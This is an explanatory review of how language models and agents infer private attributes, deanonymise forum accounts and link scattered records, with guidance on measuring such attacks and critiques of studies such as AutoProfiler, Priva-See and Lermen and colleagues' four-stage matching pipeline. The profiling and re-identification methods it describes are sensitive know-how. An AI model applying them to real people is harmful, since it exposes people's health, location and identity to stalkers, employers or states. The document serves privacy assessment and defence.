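# Inferring private health, viewing and location data with AI: how to test the risk and which technical defences work

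## Stating what must be protected, and from whom

In privacy research, inference means using other data to work out a fact that a person did not state about themselves. A shop can do this with receipts, a phone company with the masts a handset connects to, and a stranger with a few years of forum posts. Statisticians have worked on the problem for decades, because census bureaus and hospitals publish data about people who expect to stay anonymous. Older methods needed either neatly coded tables or a skilled investigator with time to spend. A large language model (LLM), which learns from text to read, write and reason about language, can make inferences directly from ordinary prose. A vision-language model can also use photographs.

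### Disclosed and inferred facts

Private information can be disclosed by the person it concerns or inferred from other data. A patient who tells an insurer about her diabetes has disclosed it, while a supermarket that reaches the same conclusion from her purchases of glucose tablets has inferred it. A household that lets a television maker log its programmes has disclosed the titles, but the maker is making an inference if it concludes from them that a couple in the house is heading for divorce. Sharing a map pin discloses a location, but a location can also be inferred from a single uncaptioned photograph of a dim bar. Mireshghallah and Li recount in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) that people began uploading such photographs to ChatGPT in April 2025, and that it often identified the place correctly.

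Most privacy controls let people limit what they disclose, for example by leaving a field blank or deleting a post. A person cannot delete a conclusion that someone else has drawn about her, and she may not know which of her posts supported it. An employer or insurer can act on that conclusion even if it is wrong.

### Three questions about the same data

An assessor can ask about attribute inference, which means predicting something about a known or pseudonymous person, such as an illness or home town. Re-identification means working out whose record it is when the record has no name. Membership inference means working out whether a given person's record was in the data behind a trained model or a published statistic.

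Suppose an addiction clinic publishes a spreadsheet of records on 400 former patients for researchers. The spreadsheet leaves out names but gives each patient's age, sex, postcode, month of admission and the substance involved. The clinic also uses the records to train a model that predicts relapse, and puts the model online. A neighbour is curious about Maria, who is 47.

If only one row shows a woman of 47 in Maria's postcode, the neighbour can tell it is hers and has re-identified the record. If four rows fit and all four list alcohol, he cannot tell which is hers. But if he already knows that she attended the clinic, he learns that she went because of alcohol, which is attribute inference without re-identification. He could also attempt attribute inference without the spreadsheet, by giving an LLM everything Maria has posted online and asking about her drinking.

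The neighbour may still learn about Maria if he has only the relapse model and not the spreadsheet. Models often respond slightly differently to records used in their training, for instance with more confidence, and he can look for that difference when he enters her details. If he concludes that her record was among the 400, he has learned that she had addiction treatment, although no column in the data states it. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, considers membership the weakest of the three disclosures in general, but makes an exception for this case, where everyone in the data shares a sensitive condition.

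The neighbour's certainty depends on how complete the data are. If the clinic treated 800 people and published half of their records, the one matching row may belong to another woman of 47, and Maria can plausibly deny that it is hers. Domingo-Ferrer treats this deniability as close to decisive, because a finding of membership is never certain unless the data cover a whole population. The logic is sound, but certainty is a high standard, since an employer choosing between two applicants needs only a strong suspicion to reject one.

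European guidance uses different terms for much of this. In a 2014 opinion on anonymisation, the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's panel of data protection authorities, named singling out, linkability and inference as the risks to check. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) loosely matches singling out with re-identification, and the Working Party's "inference" with attribute inference. Linkability, which means joining records about one person, has no counterpart in the statisticians' scheme because that scheme covers only what someone finally learns. Francis and Wagner point out in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) that the opinion gives no guidance on how much inference is too much.

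### Attackers, by what they can see

An attacker is anyone who tries to learn the private fact, including stalkers, fraudsters and firms that break no law. For an assessor, the main difference between attackers is what each can see.

A stranger can see posts, photographs and public records on the open web, and can buy more from data brokers, which are companies that collect and sell personal data gathered by others. According to Sharma, Kadri and Adler in *Brokering Safety*, an abuser looking for a former partner can get such data with one search, a few clicks and a few dollars.

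An app or advertising firm sees what its own software collects, which may include location, purchases and a device identifier. It can also buy data from brokers, and US law lets them sell data that they did not themselves collect from consumers. Companies pay well to reach the same buyer across several devices, according to an article in the California Law Review.

A television maker that uses automatic content recognition (ACR) can log a programme whichever app supplied it. ACR software identifies what is on screen by matching samples against a library.

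An AI provider sees whole conversations and any files that users attach. People tell chatbots about symptoms, debts and failing relationships. Mireshghallah and Li found that, as of September 2025, all the major providers collected consumer data unless users opted out. Anthropic had just lengthened retention from 30 days to five years for users who did not opt out.

A government that buys commercial data gets information from many apps together, and can link it to tax or border records that no private buyer holds. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) warn that governments could use such linking to identify the dissidents and journalists behind online accounts.

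No defence works against all five. One technical defence, differential privacy, mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. Another, on-device processing, keeps the data on the user's own phone or computer. A third, the trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor built to keep data hidden even from the machine's operator.

| Attacker | A defence that can help | A defence that does not |
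|---|---|---|
| Stranger with the open web | Removing clues before posting | On-device processing, since the posts are already public |
| App or advertising firm | Refusing permissions; sharing only a coarse location | A pseudonym, if the firm also holds a device identifier |
| Device maker | Switching off the sensor or the recognition software | Blocking trackers inside one app |
| AI provider | On-device models; trusted execution environments | Differential privacy in training, since the provider still receives the chats |
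| State buying commercial data | Stopping collection before a broker obtains the records | Protecting chats with an AI provider, since the location records came from elsewhere |

Researchers have studied some of these rows far more than others. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Leakage of training data accounted for 48.4% of the papers, exposure of chats through the provider for 43.6%, attribute inference for 5.8%, and the gathering of scattered public facts for 0.2%. The best-developed tools therefore protect training sets and conversations, and much less protection is available to someone whose public posts a stranger feeds to an LLM. The models' filters do not make up for this. A request to guess an author's age or city looks harmless, so it seldom triggers a refusal, as Yan, Liang and colleagues observe in *Stop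 Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026).

### Measuring an attack

To show that an attack works, its accuracy must be compared with a baseline, which is the accuracy a guesser could reach without the person's data, for example by always giving the most common answer. Francis and Wagner give the example of an attack that predicts the sex of people in an anonymised table of professions and is right 98% of the time. If the targets are construction workers and 98% of construction workers are men, an attacker can reach that accuracy by always guessing "male", without invading anyone's privacy. Comparing the result with a 50% baseline would make the attack look misleadingly alarming. They propose removing the target from the original data, training the best available predictor on everyone else, and counting as a loss of privacy only the accuracy the attack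 achieves above that predictor's.

The choice of baseline can reverse a study's conclusion. In 2014 a team studying a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin concluded that it exposed patients' private attributes, citing a 22% improvement over the baseline. Francis and Wagner note that the team had also run its attack on patients outside the training data. Compared with the results for those patients, the improvement was 3%. Jayaraman and Evans (2022) found the same weakness more widely in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* In three of four settings, always guessing the most common value beat three of the attacks they tested.

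But the right baseline depends on what the attacker already knows. Jayaraman and Evans had attackers pick out the 100 hospital patients most likely to be Hispanic. When an attacker held 5,000 similar records, 62% of the attacker's picks were correct without any access to the trained model, and 64% with full access to its internals. With only 50 similar records, the figures were 24% and 50%. The less informed attacker learned about the population from the model itself.

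Researchers disagree about whether inferences from general patterns are a privacy risk. Francis and Wagner hold that a dataset cannot violate the privacy of someone who is not in it, so they treat such inferences as neutral. Jayaraman and Evans count it as a risk whenever a model makes guesses about individuals more accurate, whether or not those individuals contributed data. A hospital deciding whether to publish should use the first standard, because it isolates what publication adds. But that standard does not count the harm to a woman whose shopping points to an illness if the model would have guessed as well without her record. Differential privacy does not prevent that harm either, because it limits what her own record adds and leaves the population's patterns in place.

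Once the baseline is fixed, three measures describe how an attack performs. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of true cases that the attacker finds. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the attacker wrongly flags. Most attacks produce a score for each person, and the attacker chooses how high a score must be to make a guess, so a cautious attacker can raise precision by accepting lower recall. Accuracy averaged over everyone is therefore misleading. In a well-known attack on film ratings released by Netflix, the researchers were highly confident about only 2 of 50 targets, according to Francis and Wagner. An average over all 50 might have made the release look safe, though it would not have been safe for those two.

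The fourth number, AUC, summarises how well a score ranks true cases above false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Like an average, it can hide serious harm to a few people. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) imagine an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. Its AUC barely differs from chance, even though the privacy of that 0.1% is completely breached. They also show that an attack can beat chance overall but fail where it is most confident. A simple membership attack on an image classifier was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images it was most confident were members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting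 the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

### The base rate

Even a low false positive rate can mislead when the condition is rare. If 10 of 1,000 people have an illness, a model that is right for 90% of those with it and 90% of those without it will flag 9 people who have the illness and 99 who don't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 9 | 1 | 10 |
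| Does not have it | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The model flags 108 people and is right about 9 of them, so its precision is 8.3%. A guesser who declared all 1,000 healthy would be 99% accurate, against the model's 90%, and would find nobody. In general, with *p* for the share of people who have the condition:

precision = (*p* × recall) ÷ (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate)

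If one person in ten had the illness, the same model's precision would be 50%. At the original rate of one in a hundred, the model could reach 95% precision with the same recall only if it flagged fewer than about one in 2,000 healthy people.

Carlini and colleagues prefer to leave *p* out, because an assessor often does not know it and attacks are easier to compare without it. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, object that omitting it hides how unreliable positive findings become when members are few. They set *p* at 10% and ask for a precision of at least 95%. The false positive rate is better for ranking attacks, but precision at a realistic *p* is the relevant measure when judging harm to a particular person.

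An attack with low precision can still do harm, though. An advertiser may be content with 8.3%, since that is eight times better than mailing everyone, and the 99 healthy people on the list bear the consequences of a diagnosis they do not have. An attacker who wants more certainty can skip doubtful cases. Lermen and colleagues estimated that their attack for matching Reddit profiles would still find about 9% of the true matches at 90% precision, even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match.

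### Practical obscurity and cost

Much of what people regard as private has never been secret. Practical obscurity is the protection a public fact has when finding it and connecting it to other facts takes too much effort. The term became well known through a 1989 U.S. Supreme Court case in which journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of a businessman named Medico. Any individual entries might have been open to anyone who visited the right courthouses, but the Court ruled that the FBI could withhold the compiled record. It saw a "vast difference" between papers scattered through courthouses, archives and police stations and a computerised summary in one place. Hartzog and Stutzman (2013), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, argue that internet users rely on obscurity perhaps more than on anything else to protect their privacy.

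An assessor has to ask what an attack costs as well as whether it is possible, because obscurity protects people only while identifying them is expensive. Lermen and colleagues stress that a skilled investigator would also recognise the clues LLMs use to unmask a pseudonymous account; the models make the search cheap. Suppose an investigator charges $500 per account. Ten thousand accounts would cost $5 million, which few attackers would pay. Lermen and colleagues paid at most $4 per profile for their automated search, and at that rate the total is $40,000. It then becomes worthwhile to include people who were never worth investigating individually.

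An attack may also be too expensive or slow to be a realistic threat. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, assessors should consider the means reasonably likely to be used, including money, time and available technology. On that ground, Jebreel and colleagues discount membership attacks that require as much computing as training the target model did. But prices fall, and someone who has copied the records can keep them until an attack becomes affordable, so assessors should date any finding that an attack is too expensive and plan to check it again.

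## Testing what a model can infer from a person's writing, photographs and files

An attribute inference test measures how often a model can work out facts about people that the tester already knows, using material such as their forum comments, camera rolls or calendars. Such tests are scarce. Mireshghallah and Li counted few papers on attribute inference, and many of those deal with an older and narrower problem, such as recovering attributes from the strings of numbers that software uses to represent text.

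### The test, step by step

1. Collect material from people whose age, home town or other attributes the tester knows, ideally because they supplied the answers themselves.
2. Delete direct statements of those answers. Otherwise the test measures reading, not inference.
3. Ask the model for each attribute, along with its reasons, a confidence score and perhaps a second and third guess.
4. Mark the guesses by rules set beforehand, such as how close a guessed age must be.
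5. Compare the accuracy for each attribute with the baseline for that attribute.

The tester can use the model's stated reasons to check whether a correct answer is based on a clue in the text, although those reasons are not always the ones that produced the answer.

Yan and colleagues give a formal version. In slightly simplified notation, person *i* has written the text *tᵢ*, and *yᵢⱼ* is the true value of that person's attribute *j*, with *k* attributes in all. The attacker places the text inside a set of instructions *P* and gives the result to a model *M*, which returns a guess *ŷᵢⱼ* for every attribute:

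(*ŷᵢ₁*, …, *ŷᵢₖ*) = *M*(*P*(*tᵢ*))

The attacker then chooses *M* and *P* to make this quantity as large as possible:

average over all people of: match(*ŷᵢ₁*, *yᵢ₁*) + … + match(*ŷᵢₖ*, *yᵢₖ*)

Here "match" is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Dividing by *k* gives ordinary accuracy. The formula has no baseline and no penalty for a wrong guess, so guessing without evidence never lowers a model's score. Yan and colleagues also report a stricter score, which assumes the attacker guesses at random whenever the model refuses. On one set of profiles, random guessing alone scored 14%.

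To see the steps at work, suppose someone writes this on a forum:

> Third night shift this week and the ward was two nurses short again. Got home, scraped the ice off the steps and found my youngest had finished the Timbits. She has provincial exams in June, so I let it go. Thirty years ago I was the one stealing doughnuts. Greetings from Winnipeg!

The tester deletes the last sentence and asks the model about the writer.

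| Clue | Conclusion | How well the clue supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Timbits, a Canadian chain's doughnuts, together with "provincial exams" | Lives in Canada | Well: the chain has American shops, but the United States has no provinces |
| Night shifts on a ward short of nurses | Works in a hospital, probably as a nurse | Fairly well: a doctor or porter could write the same |
| A daughter of exam age, and a childhood thirty years ago | Aged about 38 to 45 | Fairly well |
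| "My youngest" | Has more than one child | Well |
| None | Female | Not at all: the guess rests on most nurses being women |

Suppose the writer is actually a 44-year-old male nurse. The answer "Canada" is correct but less precise than "Winnipeg", so the tester must decide beforehand whether to count it. The answer "female" is wrong, though it would usually be right in a test set of nurses, just as "male" was for the construction workers.

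### From forum comments to automated profiling

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for these tests in *Beyond Memorization*. They used 520 Reddit profiles, containing 5,814 comments, from forums where people tend to mention personal details. The researchers read the profiles themselves, which took about 112 hours, and recorded what they could establish about eight attributes. They also rated how certain they were of each answer and how hard it was to work out. They could see which forum a comment came from and search the web for hard cases, while the nine models they tested saw only the comments.

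GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%. An age within five years counted as right. Some clues were slight. In one example, a commuter complains of waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

Part of this success came from reading direct statements, which the researchers had not removed, rather than from inference. They gave 311 of their 1,184 answers the lowest difficulty rating, which covers facts the writer had nearly stated outright. GPT-4 still located about 55% of the writers after a commercial tool had masked the place names, down from 86% before masking. Staab and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 1,900 Twitter authors from a collection split evenly between men and women. It identified the author's sex 90.2% of the time,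 compared with 50% for random guessing. The best purpose-built program in a 2018 competition had reached 82.2% on similar data.

The researchers did not publish the Reddit profiles because the profiles described real people. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko and colleagues, 2024) offers a substitute called SynthPAI, which contains more than 7,800 comments by 300 invented people, each played by a language model in discussions with the others. On these comments, Yan and colleagues measured an accuracy of 70.6% for GPT-4o, 67.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44.9% for the much smaller Llama 2 7B.

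In earlier tests, the tester had to gather the text. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoProfiler, a system in which the model does this too. It has four agents: one plans, one fetches a user's posts, one extracts personal details and one resolves contradictions. It produced an average of 86 attributes for each of 250 very active Reddit users. One man's height came from a discussion of which car to buy, where he said that he was 6'5" and that a small two-seater would not suit him.

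The division of labour improves accuracy even when the underlying model stays the same, as the last two columns show.

| Attribute | GPT-4, single request, Reddit (Staab and colleagues) | GPT-5, single request, SynthPAI (Du and colleagues) | GPT-5, AutoProfiler, SynthPAI (Du and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 89.4% | 94.8% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
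| Location | 86.2% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Age | 78.3% | 71.9% | 84.8% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| Education | 67.8% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Income | 62.5% | 68.4% | 78.9% |

Du and colleagues report that profiling Twitter users with GPT-4 costs $0.59 and takes about 30 seconds per profile, while a human profiler needs about an hour. They calculate that GPT-4 is 120 times faster and 50 times cheaper, which implies a human cost of around $30. At $0.59 per profile, the effort of reading a long posting history no longer does much to protect its author's privacy.

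Earlier image tests mostly used one picture at a time, for example to infer where someone took it. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) gives a model several photographs of one person and tests what it can infer from them together, including health and psychological traits. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025) extends the test to everyday personal videos and compares the models with human guessers.

### Asking the people concerned

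In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) had phone owners judge the inferences made about them, which researchers cannot do with forum users they never contact. They built Priva-See, an app that imitates what an advertising company could do with commonly granted permissions, and 465 adults in the United States ran it on their own phones.

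Participants gave the app access to their photos, calendars, contacts and location, and on iPhones also to their reminders. The app sent a university computing cluster up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, up to 5,000 contacts, the phone's current location and ten photographs. The photographs were chosen with a preference for screenshots, favourites and other likely sources of private detail. Two freely available Llama models, one for text and one for images, drew inferences from this data. Within about three minutes, each participant received five inferences to rate, and later saw the reasons behind them.

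About a quarter of the inferences concerned location, 17% finances, 11% relationships and 8.5% medical conditions. Fewer concerned religion, politics or sexual orientation. From a calendar entry celebrating two months on the drug Concerta, the model inferred that the owner had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. From an entry with a name and the word "ultrasound", it inferred that the owner's sister-in-law was pregnant. A paediatric genetics department in one contact list suggested that a child had a genetic condition. Neither the sister-in-law nor the child had given permission. Some of the output was copied rather than inferred, such as a policy number from a photographed insurance card.

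Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, and 30.9% somewhat or extremely inaccurate. Radway and colleagues compare this with an earlier study in which data brokers were right 24.4% of the time about people's gender and age band. The comparison makes Priva-See look better than it should, because the brokers had to answer a set question, whereas Priva-See chose its own five statements and favoured those likely to be accurate. One statement described a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income and probable dependents, which would fit millions of people. Without a baseline for such statements, nobody can tell how much of the 48.8% depended on data from the phone.

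Wrong inferences about income made up a third of the errors that participants described. The model often inferred that someone in a prosperous area was prosperous too. The sample made this mistake more likely, since 28.7% of participants earned less than $25,000 a year. Another 18.7% of errors involved the wrong date or time, and 11.9% involved the wrong person. In one case the model inferred that a participant owned or rode horses, but the person in the photographs was the participant's daughter. Radway and colleagues point out that an advertiser can still use an inference that is nearly right in this way.

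Participants rated how comfortable they would be granting each permission to a social media app, before and after the experience. Comfort fell for all four types of data. In the study's statistical model, a typical participant's odds of giving a higher comfort rating fell by about two thirds for the camera roll and by about 40% for contacts, where comfort was already low. In a final open question, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions, and 28% said they would not. Participants stated these intentions minutes after a vivid demonstration, and the researchers acknowledge that some people may have exaggerated their concern to please them.

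Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones, so accuracy itself did not seem to upset them. Some worried about what might happen if others believed something false about them, for example if a tax authority or a burglar thought they were rich.

Radway and colleagues argue that their results understate the risk. They used general-purpose models on eight processors, allowed three minutes per person, and looked at ten photographs and no location history, whereas a large company could use specialised models and years of data. Their argument is convincing for the number of facts that could be discovered. An increase in accuracy is less certain, because a larger collection also holds more out-of-date entries and more material about other people. An app with only one of the permissions would also have access to less data than Priva-See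 did.

Yu, Símon and Wilson (2026) tested how much a model could learn from a much shorter interaction. For *The Neighborhood*, they told 262 participants that they would be trying out a new social network. The other users were bots. Participants created a profile and spent at least five minutes posting, commenting, following and liking. The researchers then revealed the study's purpose and offered each participant a report of what GPT-4o could infer about them, which 218 accepted.

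GPT-4o's guesses about gender matched the recruitment company's records of the participants 78% of the time. Guessing "man" every time would have been right 52% of the time. Its guesses about age matched only 43% of the time. The study may have scored age in the same broad bands that the researchers used when choosing a model. If so, one band ran from 27 to 45 and probably included about half the participants, so guessing that band every time would probably have been more accurate than GPT-4o.

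People who were more active on the network tended to rate their reports as more accurate, but the correlation was tiny (0.093, where 1 would be perfect). Some participants had entered their region in their profile, so it was disclosed rather than inferred, and others had entered false details. The 44 people who declined a report may have been the most guarded. Afterwards, 56.7% of participants expected to think more carefully about what they do online.

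### How the results can mislead

In many of these tests the "true" answer is somebody's guess. The 85.5% for GPT-4 measures agreement with researchers who had read the same comments. Staab and colleagues had a second person label about a quarter of the data, and the two labellers agreed on 222 of 246 answers. On those 222, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 92.7%, so careless labelling does not explain its success. But the labellers and the model could all be relying on the same stereotypes. Two members of Du and colleagues' team checked 1,000 of AutoProfiler's inferences about Reddit users and accepted every one that the system had rated as high confidence, but they could check the inferences only against the posts, not with the users themselves.

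GPT-4's measured accuracy also depends on which questions Staab and colleagues scored. Their 520 profiles and eight attributes gave 4,160 possible questions, and they scored the 1,066 for which a human reader had found an answer and felt reasonably sure of it. GPT-4 matched about 911 of these answers, which is 85.5% of the questions scored but 22% of all 4,160. The 85.5% therefore measures accuracy when the text contains something to find. It does not measure how likely a randomly chosen user is to be exposed, and it excludes any false claims the model would have made on the other three quarters of the questions.

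With synthetic authors, the true answers are known because each profile is created before the comments. But a language model wrote the comments, so the clues follow the patterns a language model associates with, say, a 45-year-old engineer, and another model may recognise them more easily than a real engineer's habits. In other ways, SynthPAI is harder than real life. Its makers removed explicit clues, as the 2025 version of *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* notes. Each invented person also has only about 26 comments averaging 19 words, whereas the active Reddit users in AutoProfiler's test had 857 posts and comments each, averaging 42 words.

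A model may also know the answer from its training. Du and colleagues masked the names in tweets from well-known people, had AutoProfiler build profiles from them, and asked GPT-4 to name the person behind each profile. GPT-4 was right 92% of the time, but they had told it that the target was a public figure, and it could use what it remembered about celebrities. The result is therefore weak evidence that it could identify a stranger with no public biography. Staab and colleagues tested whether models had memorised their Reddit data by giving them the first part of 720 long comments and asking them to continue. The models reproduced almost nothing beyond web addresses and familiar jokes.

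That check can miss a model that has memorised a fact but not the wording. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), which tests guesses about ethnicity from names, uses two better controls. It tests the model on data that nobody has posted online, such as Alabama's voter file, which costs about $37,000. It also compares accuracy for voters who registered long before the model's training ended with accuracy for those who registered afterwards. Any difference was within sampling error, which is hard to explain if the model was recalling answers.

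Finally, a model may simply be giving the most common answer. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models neutral questions with no evidence about who was asking, and found that models still inferred the person's demographics. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) measured a related fault in assistants that tailor their answers to a user. These assistants made claims that went beyond the evidence in 27% of cases when suggesting a gift and in 59% when describing the user's home. A tester can detect guessing by including texts with no clues and counting how often the model answers anyway. *DAIQ* also found that instructions to abstain greatly reduced such guessing, so the test should accept "unknown" as an answer and report it separately from wrong guesses.

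## Testing whether scattered records can be joined into a profile

An attacker may learn a forum user's age, job and city without learning their name. To find the name, the attacker first describes the user from what the account contains, then matches that description to someone whose identity is already known.

Suppose an attacker has worked out that the nurse who mentioned Timbits is a man of about 44 who works in Winnipeg. If the city has 10,000 nurses, one in ten is a man, and one in twenty of those men is the right age, 50 people fit. If another post mentions a Ukrainian choir, and one nurse in a hundred sings in one, he is probably the only person who fits, and a concert programme may supply his name. No single clue identifies him, but each narrows the pool if it rules out people who fit the others. "Works nights" would rule out few hospital nurses. Lermen and colleagues cite an estimate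 by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that ZIP code, birth date and sex together single out 87% of Americans.

Until recently, the difficulty of matching posts to other records protected most forum users. Older attacks compared records that had the same columns, which forum posts lack. For example, researchers matched anonymised Netflix ratings to public film ratings.

### An agent that looks for the name

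Lermen and colleagues tested both steps on people whose names they could check. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, where people list their careers under their real names. A model summarised each user's posts, removing names, web addresses, account handles and anything else that would lead directly to the person through a search engine. It left in institutions, places, hobbies and the names of colleagues. The researchers then gave each summary to an agent, a model that uses tools such as web search over many steps, and asked it to identify the person.

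The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly, or 67%. It named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

Results on Reddit were more mixed. The agent correctly identified 13 of 25 academics, at 72% precision. It correctly identified only 9 of 36 people who had asked a software careers forum to review their CVs, at 90% precision. Many of those 36 had written about software engineering in terms that would fit thousands of others in the field.

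In these tests the researchers had made the accounts anonymous themselves. They also tried the agent on a real release, Anthropic's partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists. Of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify 9 correctly and 2 wrongly. The researchers had no list of the true identities, so they judged each match by hand. This test is closer to what a hospital or university would face when it publishes interviews, because the scientists had not linked the transcripts to their names. But scientists are unusually easy to trace, since they describe the same projects in papers published under their own names.

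### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

A test on the open web has two drawbacks. It cannot separate the agent's contribution from the search engine's, and it yields one pair of numbers for precision and recall, whereas an attacker can choose how cautious to be. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second attack that works on a fixed pool of candidates, in four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model reads each person's posts and writes a short summary of the details that might identify them, such as jobs, places, interests and remarks made in passing.
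2. **Search.** Software turns every summary into an embedding, a string of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then finds the candidates whose numbers lie closest to the target's.
3. **Reason.** A model compares the target with this shortlist and picks the likeliest match, or none. In some tests a more expensive model then checks the pick.
4. **Calibrate.** The attacker ranks the proposed matches by confidence and keeps only those above a chosen threshold.

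To rank the proposed matches, the researchers sometimes asked the model for a confidence score. In one test they ran a tournament instead, in which a model compared two matches at a time and judged which was more plausible. A tournament needs many targets, so it is useful for identifying the members of a whole forum but not for identifying one person.

The researchers tested the four stages on three kinds of join. In the first, the attacker has a LinkedIn profile and wants to find that person's Hacker News account, as a suspicious employer might. For the other two, the researchers split one Reddit user's history into halves and treated the halves as separate accounts. For comparison, they adapted the method used in the Netflix attack, which gives extra weight to rare attributes that two records share.

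| Records to join | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision, older method | Recall at 99% precision, with LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile and Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| One user's posts in two sets of film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| One user's Reddit comments before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | close to 0% | about a third |

The LinkedIn test had 987 people to find, of whom the older method found one and the new method about 445. Most of the gain came from the third stage. With search alone, recall at 99% precision was 4.4%, because the right account was often on the shortlist but not at the top. The exact size of the gain is less certain, because Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% recall in a separate analysis with the same precision and number of candidates.

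That analysis concerned the size of the pool. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. With *N* for the number of candidates, the researchers fitted this line:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(*N*)

Every tenfold increase in the pool therefore lowers the attacker's success rate by about nine percentage points. Extending the line gives 45% at a million candidates and 27% at 100 million, although nobody has tested it beyond 89,000. Being one of many users gives some protection, but much less than people might expect.

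### How much a person has to write

In the film-forum experiment, Lermen and colleagues measured how recall changes with the amount two accounts have in common. They took 9,781 Reddit users who in 2024 had posted both in the largest film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, such as one on horror. They kept only what these users had said about films. Nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places.

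At 90% precision, the attack matched 8.5% of users overall. It matched 3.1% of those with one film in common, 23.2% of those with five to nine, and 48.1% of those with ten or more. The last group had only 241 people, who may also have written more about each film. Still, harmless-looking opinions about films were enough to join almost half the accounts in that group.

Prose makes records easier to link because it contains more detail than a rating. Lermen and colleagues give an invented example in which two accounts praise the same actor in the same rooftop fight under neon signs. Thousands of people might give that film seven out of ten, but few would mention those details.

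Abandoning an account and opening another is a common precaution, but it does little for someone who keeps writing about the same town, trade and hobbies. In the test with a one-year gap, each user had written at least 100 comments on either side of the gap, and the researchers removed everything in between so that shared news events would not reveal the match. The attack still joined about a third of the pairs at 99% precision.

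### When most targets have no match

In all three tests every target had a match in the pool. A real attacker cannot count on that, since many forum users have no LinkedIn page or second account. The formula for precision then needs another term. With *p* for the share of targets who do have a match:

precision = (*p* × recall) ÷ (*p* × recall + *p* × wrong matches + (1 − *p*) × false alarms)

"Wrong matches" is the share of matchable targets for whom the attacker names the wrong person. "False alarms" is the share of unmatchable targets for whom the attacker names anyone.

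Lermen and colleagues used this formula to estimate that the attack would find 9% of true matches at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. That estimate is fragile. Among a million such targets, 100 have a match and the attack finds 9 of them, so 90% precision allows only one false match. The researchers had about 5,000 unmatchable users to test on. A single false alarm among those would correspond to 200 in a million, and precision would drop to about 4%. The estimate therefore depends on the attack having made no false alarms in about 5,000 tries at its most confident setting, which is impressive but cannot establish a rate of one in a million. The researchers warn that the measure varies a great deal when matches are rare.

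### Why the test subjects were easier than careful users

Testers need to know which accounts really belong to the same person, and people whose accounts can be matched with certainty are seldom trying to hide. Someone who links his forum account to LinkedIn has probably never been careful about what he posts on the forum. Even after testers delete the link, his posts may still mention his old university or a colleague's name, which a whistleblower would have left out from the start. Tests that split one account's history and try to rejoin the halves have a similar fault. Both halves come from one person using one account in one frame of mind, whereas someone with a separate account for, say, a drinking problem may discuss nothing else on it.

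Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for these reasons. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real accounts, so a cautious attacker's guess is likely to be right in any setting. That conclusion does not follow, because precision also depends on the number of right guesses. If the agent that named 226 Hacker News users correctly and 25 wrongly were tested on 338 careful users, named only 23 correctly and again made 25 mistakes, its precision would be 48%. The attacker could require more confidence before naming anyone, but would then identify even fewer users.

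Other evidence also suggests that carefully removing detail helps. Lermen and colleagues cite an evaluation by Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus in which LLMs re-identified many people from Wikipedia text but struggled with anonymised court decisions. The 67% is a fair warning for a professional who has written about work for years under one username, but a poor estimate for someone who keeps an account to one subject and gives no specific details.

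### From a name to a dossier

An attacker who starts with a name has an easier task, because they only need to find facts about a known person. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes an AI platform that took a name and compiled details of the person's career, collaborators and approximate location, along with partly exposed e-mail addresses and phone numbers.

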